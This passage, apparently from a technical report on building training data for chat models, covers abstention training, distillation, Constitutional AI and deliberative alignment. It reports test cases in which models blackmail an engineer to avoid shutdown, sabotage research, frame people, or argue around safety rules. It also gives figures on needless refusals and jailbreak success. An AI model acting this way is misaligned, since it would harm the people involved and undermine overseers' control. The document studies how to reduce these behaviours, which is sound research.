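Another option is to train the model to respond with "I don't know." Gekhman and colleagues substituted this response for the answers to unknown questions in a set that was half known and half unknown. The model then answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Out of 100 questions, that is about 36 right, 22 wrong and 41 unanswered, compared with 43 right and 57 wrong before. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

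### How Reflection AI taught Beam when to abstain

Reflection AI used this idea for Beam, its first open-weight model. The company automatically generated short factual questions, each with one answer, from web documents in the pretraining data. One question was who invented "Two-Alarm Chili" (Wick Fowler, a Texas newspaperman). Reflection AI removed questions that were ambiguous, time-sensitive or impossible to answer from the source document.

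An earlier saved version (checkpoint) of Beam then answered each question 16 times at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how long the model works before it answers. Reflection AI sorted the questions by the mix of responses. The counts below are invented to illustrate the rules.

| Responses to one question | What goes into the dataset |
|---|---|
| 11 abstentions, 5 wrong | one of the abstentions |
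| 12 correct, 4 abstentions | one of the correct answers |
| 4 abstentions, 12 wrong | nothing, because abstentions are not the majority |
| 9 correct, 2 abstentions, 5 wrong | nothing, because the question has both correct and wrong answers |

Sampling across the six effort levels and keeping one response per question produced a set with about 66% abstentions and 33% correct answers. The set makes up 0.91% of the examples and 0.03% of the tokens in the SFT data for the model meant to have the company's values.

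No outside teacher could supply these labels, because the right response depends on what Beam has stored in its parameters. A stronger teacher might name Wick Fowler, which would train Beam to assert an unfamiliar fact if it had not learned the name, while a weaker teacher might abstain where Beam could have answered. Another model could write "I don't know", but a developer would still have to question Beam to find out which prompts should get that response. Even the earlier checkpoint gives only approximate labels, since Reflection AI describes the boundary of what the model knows as specific to the checkpoint after SFT.

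The reference answers came from the source documents, so the labels did not depend on Beam's rating of its own accuracy. People wrote neither the questions nor the responses in this set, but the same method would work with human-written questions that have known answers.

These examples were meant to prepare the model for reinforcement learning, which can only strengthen abstention if the model already abstains sometimes. Reinforcement learning gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. If a model's chance of being right is p, answering scores p points on average, which is more than abstaining scores only when p is above 0.5. Of the test questions that Beam declined at low effort, it answered 41% wrongly at high effort before reinforcement learning and 12% afterwards. Its accuracy on questions it could already answer stayed roughly stable. The drop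 in wrong answers came during reinforcement learning, so it doesn't measure the effect of the SFT examples.

### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation lets another model train the student without writing the responses. The student answers an instruction, and the teacher reads the answer and calculates the probability it would have given each token. In Thinking Machines' version, the penalty for a token is

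log p(student) − log p(teacher)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the penalty is 2.3, and training makes the student less likely to write that token in that context. If the teacher gives it 0.6, the penalty is −0.18, which is a small reward. The student gets feedback on every token, including those after a mistake that the teacher would never have made.

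Thinking Machines first trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 teacher-written reasoning examples, which brought it to 60% on the 2024 AIME. On-policy distillation with about 77,000 prompts then raised it to 70%. Extrapolating from the earlier trend, the company estimates that reaching 70% through supervised fine-tuning would take two million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much computing. It also cites results from the Qwen team, whose model scored 74.4% after on-policy distillation and 67.6% after reinforcement learning. Distillation used a tenth of the processor time that reinforcement learning did.

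Reflection AI used on-policy distillation to train one student model from two specialised models, one for reasoning and computer tasks and one for conversation and values. Supervised fine-tuning on both models' data, including responses sampled from them, did not fully reproduce their skills. On-policy distillation brought the student to about their level in most areas. The conversation and values model was the only teacher for safety, identity and open-ended conversation.

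The student writes every response under this method, but the teacher's probabilities determine which behaviour becomes more common. A dataset record that named only the author of each response would therefore omit the main source of the values the student learns. The method produces no fixed set of responses to publish. It also needs the teacher's token probabilities, which a commercial service may not provide. For teachers that return only text, *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* rewrites the teacher's corrections in the student's style before training.

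In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use the same model as student and teacher, but give the teacher a worked example in its input. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose the right software tool for 42% of requests without an example and for all of them with the relevant example. The student writes responses without seeing the example, and training uses those responses to move the student towards the teacher.

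The method also worked for new facts. In a test on natural disasters from 2025, it got 89% of answers fully correct, compared with 80% for SFT. On questions that used the facts indirectly, it scored 98%, compared with 80% for SFT. It took about four times as long as SFT. A 3B model did worse with the method than with SFT because the model made poor use of the examples, while a 14B model did seven points better with the method. The student models also sometimes picked up phrases such as "Based on the text..." when there was no text.

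### What self-generated data cannot do

Filtering a model's responses by agreement, or by the model's own judgement, can leave its most stable errors in the data, because a model that gives the same wrong answer 16 times looks consistent. Yang, Chen and Reflection AI all used an outside reference to check answers. Requests for advice have no such reference, so a developer needs people or a separate judge model to find the errors.

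The responses can also express more confidence than the student's ability justifies. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model expresses less doubt while solving a problem when it is given a lot of information about the solution. Students trained towards that behaviour wrote shorter solutions, and their maths performance fell by up to 40%. Performance suffered on unfamiliar problems, where expressing doubt helps a model change its approach.

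Sampling also can't yield examples of a behaviour that the model never produces. Reflection AI could collect abstentions only because earlier training had already rewarded the checkpoint for them. Shenfeld and colleagues had difficulty turning a model that answers directly into one that writes out its reasoning. The same applies to values. If an assistant flatters its users, training it on its own responses will help to preserve the flattery.

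### When to mix the two sources

A base model can't reliably write an assistant's answers, so a developer starting from one first needs responses from a teacher model or from people. Thinking Machines follows this order, using supervised fine-tuning on outside responses to make new behaviour possible and then on-policy training to refine it.

If a model has already been trained as an assistant, it makes sense to teach it a missing skill with responses from another source, and to include its own responses to a broad range of instructions to preserve its existing behavior. No experiment here establishes the best ratio of the two. A sensible test is to try a few mixtures, measure old skills and refusals as well as the new skill, and regenerate the model's own responses each epoch if its scores on old skills or refusals fall.

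Using a stronger teacher can still be worthwhile. In *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026), SFT on a stronger model's highest-scoring responses slightly beat preference training on the student's own. But *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) found that removing self-generated data from a safety teacher's training led to a worse student.

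Reflection AI chose which model's responses to use according to where the answer comes from. For questions about long documents, it sampled responses from an open-weight model and kept the best. The facts are in the document, so the student model can learn to find them without memorising anything. When a response had to draw on the model's own knowledge, the company often used older Beam checkpoints.

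## Steering the responses with written principles

Whichever model answers the instructions, the developer can change its answers by changing what it reads first. The usual method is to write down some principles, show them to the teacher alongside each instruction, and delete them before training. The student sees only the instruction and the answer, and learns to answer as if it had read the principles. Researchers call this context distillation. In symbols:

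response ~ p_teacher( · | principles, instruction)

loss = −log p_student(response | instruction)

The tilde means "sampled from". The principles are part of the condition in the first line but not in the second, so the student can lower its loss only by encoding their effect in its parameters.

Suppose the teacher model's prompt includes a principle to mention legal options only when the user asks about them. When a user requests an email to a landlord, the teacher leaves out a warning about tenancy law. The student model is trained on the request and the email, neither of which explains the omission. It has to learn the principle from many such pairs, unless the teacher includes its reasons in the response, in which case the student is trained to predict those tokens too.

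Instead of training on the principles, developers could put them at the start of every conversation, but this takes up space each time, and the effect can fade. In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) inserted passages from Project Gutenberg books between a set of safety instructions and a jailbreak. As the passages got longer, the model resisted fewer attacks, until it did worse than the same model without the instructions. When Lowet and Kurzeja trained principles into a small set of added parameters, the protection held at every length.

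### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes an early form of the method that Anthropic used to make a helpful assistant less harmful. The researchers gave the assistant requests meant to provoke bad answers. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the assistant recommends an app. A program then prompts the assistant to criticise its answer according to a written principle, and the assistant responds that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy. When the program prompts it for a rewrite, the assistant advises against the idea. The training pair is the original request and the rewritten answer, without the principle or the criticism.

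Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each of four rounds in which a model revised its response. They trained a base model on the revisions from all four rounds. The first revision almost always removed most of the harmful content. Using more principles didn't improve the harmlessness scores, though it made the revisions more varied. Having the model criticize its response before revising it helped small models but made no noticeable difference with large ones.

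People wrote 56% of the prompts, a smaller share than the method's reputation as a human-prompted dataset might suggest. Crowd workers wrote 42,496 of the hostile prompts, and a model generated another 140,335 from examples. To keep the student useful, Bai and colleagues added 135,296 ordinary prompts, all written by people. Each hostile prompt had four revised responses, while each ordinary prompt had two answers from the original assistant, so only about 44% of the responses were to human-written prompts.

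Anthropic later stopped using human-written instructions for one part of its training. *Claude's Character* (2024) describes how Claude wrote user messages relevant to a list of desired traits, answered them with the traits in view, and ranked its own answers. Researchers wrote the list and checked by hand how each trait changed the model's behaviour.

### Deliberative alignment

Constitutional AI trains the student on improved answers but never on the text of the principles. *Deliberative alignment* (OpenAI, 2024) teaches reasoning models the text as well. OpenAI starts with a model trained to be helpful, without safety data. It puts the relevant safety policy in the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message), and the model generates its reasoning and an answer. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompt, filters the results with a reward model that is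 given the policy, and trains the student on both the reasoning and the answers. Finally, it applies reinforcement learning with the same reward model.

The reasoning refers to the policy, so the student learns some of its content and how to apply it. In OpenAI's example, a user writes in a simple cipher to ask for a payment method that the police can't trace. The o1 model decodes the message in its reasoning, works through the policy on illicit behaviour, and refuses.

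OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better and refused fewer harmless requests than GPT-4o and several competitors' models. These models differ in much more than their safety training, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from deliberative alignment.

Reflection AI used a variant for Beam. A judge model discarded answers that helped with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. In an added step, a separate model then rewrote the reasoning to read as general thinking about safety, without reciting the policy. In multi-turn conversations, Reflection AI trained the student only on the last response. The data could therefore include conversations where the assistant had already said something harmful, and the student would learn to recover without learning the earlier mistake.

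### Good behaviour without good reasons

The most detailed evidence on how to write the responses comes from Anthropic. Some Claude 4 models had behaved badly in fictional tests, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this in *Teaching Claude Why*. They mainly measured how often models misbehaved, on average, in three kinds of scenario: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Each scenario gives the model a goal and an unethical way to achieve it. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases.

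Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts of scenarios that resembled the test, keeping only those where the assistant behaved well. This only lowered the rate of bad behavior on the test to 15%. Filtering by the score of Anthropic's preference model, which rates responses during ordinary training, worked even less well. They suspect that the preference model's scores were unreliable in such situations.

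The researchers then added instructions to the system prompt while the model generated its responses, and removed them before training. The best version of these instructions told the assistant to think about the role of AI in the world, admit uncertainty, follow established rules, object openly to unjust ones and leave the final decision to people. Training on these responses reduced the misbehaviour rate to about 3%.

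In both sets of transcripts, the assistant refuses to act unethically, but under the added instructions it spends more of its answer explaining why. In one transcript, it lists its obligations, calls the measure its employer uses unfair, and decides to object through proper channels. Kutasov and colleagues had turned off the model's private reasoning, so these explanations appear in the visible answer, which the student trains on. The two sets may differ in other ways too, but size doesn't explain the result, because the findings were similar when the researchers cut each dataset to exactly 8,000 transcripts.

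| Data used to train Claude Sonnet 4 further | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind, written under added instructions | about 29 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |

The paper says that removing one step made the result 19 times worse, at a rate of 19%, which implies the 1% in the last row. The difficult advice set thus performed as well as a set about 28 times as large that Anthropic had built to resemble the test.

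### The difficult advice dataset

In the difficult advice dataset, the user has the ethical problem and the assistant only gives advice. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting round some form of oversight. Kutasov and colleagues describe six steps:

1. Split the constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave, into sections that different prompts can address.
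2. Generate scenarios where a user needs help with a difficult problem of fairly high stakes, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated work.
3. Have Claude draft the user's prompt.
4. Have Claude review the draft and improve it.
5. Generate an answer, with an added instruction that encourages Claude to follow the constitution.
6. Have Claude read the whole exchange next to the relevant section of the constitution and rewrite the answer to fit it as closely as possible.

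In one example, the head of cybersecurity for a power grid asks how much of the network automatic defences should be able to affect without human approval. The current limit is 10%, and the user wants to raise it because attackers are exploiting the approval delay. The response gives no number, because the grid's staff, its leadership and perhaps regulators should decide, but it suggests separate limits for reversible and irreversible measures and ways to speed up approval. A user who wanted a figure might find this evasive. The response reflects the constitution's support for human oversight, which another developer might weigh differently.

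Kutasov and colleagues repeated the experiment without some of the steps. Without step 4, the rewriting of prompts, the misbehaviour rate was 2%, too close to the full version's rate to count as a difference. Without step 6, the final rewriting of answers, it was 19%, hardly better than with no training.

The second result suggests that showing the principles to the teacher may not be enough. Without step 6, Claude still wrote the answers under an added instruction, but training on them had very little effect on the student. An added instruction had been enough to bring the rate down to 3% when the scenarios closely resembled the test. Data that differs more from the test may have to express the principles more fully for the student to apply them elsewhere. A developer should have the teacher check its finished answer against the written principles, as Bai and colleagues did. Kutasov and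 colleagues expect that newer models could combine steps 5 and 6.

The advice data also produced the best overall score on an older version of Anthropic's broader automated test for misaligned behaviour, beating both sets of test-like scenarios. This matters more than the 1%, because training on scenarios that resemble a test can improve a model's behaviour on that test without fixing the underlying problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved more often than later models in situations far from its training data.

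Claude Sonnet 4 was both teacher and student. Kutasov and colleagues did not use the larger Claude Opus 4 as the teacher because it misbehaved more often in these scenarios. Anthropic ran these tests on its own models, mostly small and mid-sized ones, and the researchers warn that other developers might get different results.

### What this means for human instructions

Models wrote both the instructions and the responses in the difficult advice dataset. Humans mainly contributed the constitution, along with short notes on how to write the prompts. The dataset is therefore evidence about how to write responses, but only indirect evidence about hybrid datasets.

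The method doesn't require model-written instructions, though. The added principles affect only the response, so a developer can apply them to a chat log without changing what users wrote. A larger problem is that the principles would barely change the responses to most requests in a log. A teacher model would write much the same recipe or spreadsheet formula with or without a constitution. Kutasov and colleagues generated scenarios specifically to test each principle, while a developer working from a log would have to search for requests that do so. If the log has too few, the developer can add model-written ones.

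According to the notes on prompts, the simulated users in model-written requests tend to introduce themselves by name, give far too much context and organise their messages too neatly. But leaving prompts unrewritten made no clear difference, so realistic wording may matter less here than a good range of dilemmas. No experiment has compared human-written and model-written dilemmas while keeping the principles and teacher the same.

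Developers can also vary the context around a human request. In a reinforcement learning experiment, Kutasov and colleagues kept the users' messages unchanged but added more varied system prompts and descriptions of software tools that the model didn't need. Misbehaviour on the blackmail-type tests then fell somewhat faster. The same approach might work for SFT on human instructions, and trying it would take almost no effort.

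### Tests on open models

Lowet and Kurzeja adapted the advice method to four families of small open models. Claude Opus 5 wrote about 18,000 advice conversations and stories based on Anthropic's constitution, none of which included a harmful request or a jailbreak. It also wrote a control set of similar size based on a handbook about careful work that contained nothing about values. Any effect of polished writing or good formatting should appear with both datasets.

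Training Qwen3.5-4B, the main model in the study, on the constitution set made jailbreaks succeed less often, while training it on the control set made them succeed more often. Against attacks that build up over several turns, the constitution set raised the share the model resisted by about 15 percentage points. Subtracting the parameter changes from the control set doubled this gain to about 30 points. With or without the subtraction, the model almost stopped leaking embarrassing information in tests like Anthropic's. These results are good evidence that the content of the principles matters, although the effects were somewhat smaller and less consistent in the other three model families.

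*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that the SFT stage of deliberative alignment gave mixed results on tests where an email agent learns that it may be replaced. The paper's own method adds an earlier stage that trains the model on documents discussing the principles and the reasons for them.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before either method | 68% misaligned | 54% |
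| Principled answers with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents first, then principled answers | 5% | 7% |

With much more training data, answers with reasoning caught up on Qwen3-32B, so the documents may mainly save data.

A small experiment in the same paper shows why the documents help. Li and colleagues trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on documents that attributed an assistant's cheese preferences to affordability, and another on documents that attributed them to loyalty to America. They then trained both copies on the same conversations, in which the assistant preferred some cheeses to others. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The responses in the conversations fit either principle, so the documents determined which one each copy applied to other topics.

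*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) reports less encouraging results. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on a constitution with five rules, using documents, answers written with the constitution in the prompt and trained on without it, and reinforcement learning. The model learned the rules that were easiest to measure, such as preferring American companies. But on a test of the kind Anthropic used, it took harmful actions somewhat more often than before with two of the three versions of the constitution, and about as often with the third. Its score on a test of lying ended close to where it began. The study shows that a model can adopt a constitution's stated preferences without becoming safer in general, though it isn't a failed replication of Anthropic's work, because it used different rules, data and models.

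All three of these studies have authors with links to Anthropic. Researchers at the University of Maryland, who had no such link, tested deliberative alignment on 42 pairings of teacher and student models. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) found that larger teachers gave safer answers but did not reliably produce safer students. Small teachers clearly damaged their students' general performance. Qwen2.5-14B lost about half of its general performance after training on reasoning from a 1.5B model.

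Training on principled answers also evidently leaves some of the students' old behaviour in place. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful request, many of the requests that first got an unsafe answer got safe ones more than half the time. The unsafe answers were closer to what the student would have written before training. The researchers therefore chose the answer least like the old model's, which lowered the success rate of three sets of attacks by 28% to 35% on average.

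### Reciting principles and arguing around them

A student model trained on reasoning about a policy can quote the policy and still break it. Kutasov and colleagues checked for this in models they had trained on documents about the constitution. Models that remembered more of the constitution also gave better answers to open questions about values and blackmailed less often, so the models weren't only memorising. But they answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, which suggests that they had partly learned facts about a character called Claude.

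Models can also reinterpret a rule to permit what it forbids, which Li and colleagues call policy misuse. It appeared in 20% of cases with Qwen2.5-32B after training on five bare rules. Splitting the rules into more detailed ones reduced it to 12%, and explaining the reasons behind them reduced it to 2%. The figures for Qwen3-32B were 6%, 2% and 0%.

Khursheed and colleagues found no such benefit from reasons when later training worked against the rules by rewarding the model for answering harmful requests phrased as maths problems. Versions with and without reasons for the rules did about equally well. After 60 steps, the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests and the versions with a constitution to 60%, but by 120 steps the gap had almost closed. The reasoning before 92% of the constitution models' harmful answers contained an argument that the rules didn't apply,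 for instance that a home-made knife is "just a small weapon", compared with 34% for the original model.

Their constitution's reason for following the rules was that doing so served American interests. That is an odd reason to avoid harm, so the experiment provides little evidence about better reasons. It does suggest that principled SFT data can't protect a model from badly chosen rewards later. Kutasov and colleagues say their own methods have the same limitation.

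### Needless refusals

A teacher model given safety rules tends to look for violations, and a student trained on its responses learns to refuse requests that only sound dangerous. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, gave three open models a long list of detailed rules before each request. All three became less helpful on safe requests, such as a question about how to "eliminate" jobs at a company. The rules also didn't reliably make the models safer. One automated attack's success rate fell from 84% to 56% against Deepthought-8B, a reasoning model, but rose from 44% to 78% against Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

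Short rules with worked examples did better. Jin and colleagues trained the two 8B models on 500 harmful requests from a public collection, paired with different kinds of response. The table gives the success rate of the same attack after training.

| Responses in the training data | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Deepthought-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 44% | 84% |
| A fixed refusal, no reasoning | 37% | 51% |
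| Reasoning from detailed rules | 38% | 80% |
| Reasoning from short rules and cases | 30% | 79% |

Fixed refusals protected Deepthought best, but they made both models much more likely to refuse harmless requests. Cases reduced helpfulness somewhat, but less than detailed rules did. *Mitigating the Safety–Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* similarly argues that context distillation from explicit rules creates too rigid a link between remembering a rule and refusing.

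A constitution that covers more than safety can still make a model refuse more harmless requests. In Lowet and Kurzeja's tests, the version with the control changes subtracted refused harmless requests 10 to 18 percentage points more often than the original model. The developer can weaken the constitution's effect when the model is in use, but this reduces the protection.

The wording of the principles can affect how often a model gives stock replies. In Anthropic's earlier work, crowd workers judging harmlessness often rewarded evasive responses, so the assistant learned to say that it couldn't answer. Bai and colleagues wanted the model to explain its objections instead, and the revised answers were rarely evasive. But too much of the later reinforcement learning produced another stock reply, which told users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting some principles to discourage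 overreaction seemed to reduce the problem.

The choice of instructions also matters. Reflection AI included harmless requests that sound harmful. After each round, it also trained a model, looked for prompts that the model wrongly answered or wrongly refused, and added them to the next round's data. There was still a trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Later reinforcement learning raised refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms and cut compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%, and the final distillation stage reversed much of both changes. The released model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. Increasing model size helped more than any data change the company reports. Going from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters with the same data nearly halved needless refusals, though the larger model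 handled harmful requests slightly worse.

### When the teacher misreads the principles

The student learns the teacher's interpretation of the principles, including its mistakes. Bai and colleagues found that their 52-billion-parameter model often made inaccurate or exaggerated criticisms of its own answers. Most of the revisions were still improvements, because "remove anything harmful" is easy to follow even when the criticism is wrong. A principle about when to defer to a user's judgement is easier to misapply.

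Filtering catches only some of these errors, since the filter is usually another model reading the same text. Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o to screen their rule-based training data. In the case-based data, they still found refusals with no reasoning and flawed reasoning that led the model to help with a harmful request. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's result under attack points to another risk, because a teacher model that becomes easier to attack when given the rules would write worse training data with them than without them.

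Developers can look for such errors before training by having the teacher answer a few hundred real instructions with and without the principles, then reading the pairs that differ most. If the principles change answers to ordinary requests or leave answers to difficult ones unchanged, the developer can rewrite the principles and test them again for very little money. Making the same correction after training requires generating the responses again.

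## Which steps models do and where people check or edit

In a hybrid dataset, a person often writes only one message. A model may then reword it, play the user in later turns, write reasoning, answer, revise the answer, translate the text, or filter or score the results. The values in the finished data depend on which people or models did each step and how much people checked afterwards.

Ma and colleagues' LMSYS-based set, RE-WILD and Beam's conversation data all take their first instructions from chat logs. For NADA (Normative Alignment Data), seven experts in Islamic thought wrote the questions, and wrote or edited most of the answers, to give a model a particular ethical outlook (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026, *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*). The table compares the four datasets, but covers only the WildChat part of RE-WILD and only the Beam examples that start from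 WildChat. A dash marks a step that the developers do not describe.

| Step | LMSYS-based set | RE-WILD | Beam | NADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First instruction | website visitors | chatbot users | chatbot users | experts |
| Rewording or adding to it | – | – | a model adds requirements to some | – |
| Later user turns | none | the same users | a model | none |
| Reasoning | – | – | a model | – |
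| Response | Llama-3.1-405B or Gemma-2-27B | Qwen2.5-72B | a model | experts, with models' help |
| Revision | – | – | Reflection AI shortened the reasoning | experts, then a model for grammar and style |
| Translation | DeepL, for the Japanese version | – | – | a model |
| Filtering | moderation tool and simple rules | – | rules and judge models | experts |
| Scoring | a model, for some comparisons | – | – | experts, and a model for general quality |

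Every step that Ma and colleagues describe after collection is automatic. A model also did the scoring for the size-matched comparisons with Magpie, and Gemma-2-27B-IT scored its own responses. Such scores are a weak substitute for human review. In the *MAIN* experiments, Yang and colleagues found that filtering pairs by a model's score worked no better than leaving them unfiltered. They attribute this to the scorer, which had been trained on ordinary examples rather than on judging how well a response fits its instruction.

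RE-WILD keeps every message that WildChat's users sent, so people wrote the later user turns as well as the first. Those later turns were replies to ChatGPT, but the new responses come from Qwen, so they may not fit together. For example, a user may complain about a mistake that ChatGPT made but Qwen didn't. Feuer and Hegde report that different models' responses to the same prompt are unusually similar, which should make such mismatches less common.

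### Simulated users in Beam's conversations

For Beam, Reflection AI avoided the mismatch by having a model write the user's follow-up messages. It started from heavily filtered WildChat prompts, sent up to August 2025, with a limit of three identical prompts per cluster. It wanted a variety of topics, such as finance, entertainment and education, and of conversation types, such as brainstorming, casual chat and editing. A model answered each prompt and the simulated user wrote any follow-ups, producing conversations of 1 to 32 turns.

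Reflection AI then cleaned the results:

- It cut a conversation short at the first response that repeated an earlier one word for word, or at the first follow-up message that a judge model considered unnecessary.
- It removed conversations where the response revealed system or developer instructions for no good reason. Otherwise the student would learn to bring up instructions that the user never gave.
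- It checked responses to questions about current events and to tasks that needed live data or missing tools, and removed those where the model guessed. A made-up exchange rate would go, for example, while an admission that the model couldn't look up the rate could stay.

These conversations went into the SFT data for the model meant to have the company's values, one of two models that Reflection AI later combined into Beam. The shares below are of that model's data, not of all the data Beam learned from.

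| Part of the SFT data | Examples | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Data shared with the reasoning and computer-task model | 57.96% | 56.18% |
| Working with users and software tools | 17.33% | 9.99% |
| Open-ended conversations | 15.10% | 24.53% |
| Questions about long documents | 3.78% | 8.56% |
| Following instructions over several turns | 2.83% | 0.51% |
| Safety | 1.62% | 0.18% |
| Knowing when to abstain | 0.91% | 0.03% |
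| The model's identity | 0.48% | 0.01% |

The open-ended conversations contain about 136 times as many tokens as the safety examples. If the loss counts every token equally, this model probably learned much more about tone, candour and giving advice from the open-ended conversations than from the safety examples.

People wrote very little of this text. In an average WildChat exchange, the real user writes about 40% of the tokens. If a simulated user continues the conversation and each exchange is the same length, the real user's share falls to 10% after four turns, 2.5% after 16 and 1.3% after 32. Beam's examples also contain reasoning, which lowers the share further. The real user chose the subject, but a model wrote every later request. Reflection AI's staff wrote some examples by hand for the part about the model's identity, which makes up 0.01% of the tokens.

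Training with simulated users can also give a model bad habits. Reflection AI used simulated users in tasks where the model works with software tools, for example as a customer service agent. In some tasks, the simulated user left out some details at the start, so the model had to ask for them. After training on this data, the model began asking needless questions in ordinary conversations.

Reflection AI corrected the problem during reinforcement learning with two grading models. One penalised unnecessary content, such as follow-up questions, and the other penalised responses that withheld content, for example by asking for clarification instead of answering. Reflection AI weighted each penalty according to how often that kind of flag matched human labels.

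In the dataset for following instructions over several turns, models also shaped the requests. Reflection AI generated extra requirements for WildChat prompts and planned when the simulated user would introduce, change or drop them. For example, a prompt that asked only for a travel plan might become a conversation in which the simulated user insists on short paragraphs, then changes their mind three turns later.

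Reflection AI rewrote the reasoning in its multi-turn conversations to be shorter and less formulaic. This made no difference to the SFT model's score on the company's own conversation test, but the score then rose much faster during reinforcement learning. Testing only the SFT model would have missed this benefit.

### A year of expert work on NADA

NADA's experts aimed to express one ethical framework, not to represent what Muslims in general believe. Under this framework, a response should separate facts from moral judgements, distinguish scholarly consensus from majority and minority opinions, and point out assumptions built into the question. The response need not prescribe anything where Islamic tradition leaves a matter to individual choice.

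All seven experts had a doctorate or were working towards one. They formed three teams, each under a senior scholar, and earned a fee for each example. Over about a year, they drew questions from public debates, teaching and their own fields, and typed them into a web tool that showed responses from three models side by side. One of the models was a commercial frontier model, and another was the model the researchers planned to train. The tool could have shown more responses, but reading so many long ones tired the experts.

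The experts labelled each response great, acceptable or unacceptable, and kept a question only if at least one response was unacceptable. Sometimes they first chose a distinction that a good answer should make, then wrote a question to test whether models made it.

For each question they kept, the experts wrote an answer from scratch, edited a model's response, adapted outside sources or accepted a model's response unchanged. They usually wrote a new answer if the model's response had a fundamental mistake or lacked an essential distinction. Colleagues reviewed the answers, and team leads also checked other teams' work. The teams dropped a few questions that reviewers couldn't agree on, so the dataset lacks some of the most contested cases.

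A model then edited the approved text for grammar, formatting and style, and was meant to leave the substance unchanged. A model also translated every example so that each exists in Arabic and English. A separate tool found quotations from the Qur'an and from hadith (reports of the Prophet's words and deeds) and replaced them with verified versions. The experts checked 50 translated examples per team, about 5% of the total, for changes in meaning.

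Of the 2,782 responses, 543 (19.5%) came word for word from a model before this polishing. The other 80.5% include lightly edited model drafts, which Sencar and colleagues count as human-written. For every example, a model also supplied the wording in one of the two languages. The share of text that an expert wrote and no model altered must be small, although the experts' judgement affected every answer.

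To test NADA, Sencar and colleagues trained a 4B Gemma model with and without it. NADA made up only 0.1% of the full training set of about 2.94 million SFT examples. The three team leads each wrote 50 new questions, and all three compared the two models' responses without knowing which was which. They preferred the model trained with NADA in 51.3% of 450 judgements and the other model in 14.4%. They called 19.8% a tie and said both responses failed in 14.4%. Scores on general Arabic and English benchmarks barely changed.

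This is a large effect for so few examples, but the test has several weaknesses. One is that the judges had designed the framework and supervised the data, so they were looking for the qualities they had tried to build into it. Outside experts might care less about those qualities.

The judges also often disagreed with each other. Fleiss' κ measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

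where P is how often two judges agree and Pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. A value of 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Over all the comparisons κ was 0.142. For the comparison above it was 0.183, which works out at agreement about 46% of the time, where chance would give 34%. Some of the disagreement came from strictness, since one team lead said that both responses failed in 32% of cases and the other two in about 6%. All three still preferred the model trained with NADA overall, by margins of 28 to 44 percentage points, so the direction of the result is more reliable than any single verdict.

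Length is harder to rule out as an explanation. Responses from the model trained with NADA averaged 340 words, compared with 152 for the other model, and longer responses won more often. Part of the extra length is intended, because the framework asks for context and competing opinions. The experiment can't separate the effect of that content from a preference for longer answers.

Sencar and colleagues also did not isolate the effect of the experts' writing, because they did not train a model on the same questions with answers from a strong teacher model given the framework in its prompt. Some of the improvement may come from choosing questions that models answer badly, regardless of who writes the answers.

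The experts' labels also yielded 5,386 preference pairs without a separate round of annotation. Adding them to preference training gave a small further lead over the SFT data alone (28.0% to 20.9%, with 36.4% ties), but the gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.166).

The three teams' methods differed enough for a rough comparison. "Quality score" is the average 1-to-5 rating that Gemma-3-27B gave each team's answers for general qualities such as clarity. The last two columns show how often the judges preferred each model on that team's 50 test questions.

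| Team | Responses | Word for word from a model | Quality score | With NADA preferred | Without NADA preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,303 | 0.2% | 4.90 | 80.0% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 1,060 | 47.3% | 3.87 | 33.3% | 20.7% |
| 3 | 419 | 9.5% | 3.91 | 40.7% | 16.0% |

The team that accepted the most unedited responses saw the smallest improvement, and the team that accepted almost none saw by far the largest. This makes sense, because a model has less to learn from responses that models already give. But three teams are too few to establish a pattern, and their subjects differed. Over half of Team 2's questions were theological, while Team 1 asked more about politics and medicine. Team 3 saw more improvement than Team 2 with well under half as many responses, which suggests that the number of responses isn't decisive.

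### What an edit changes

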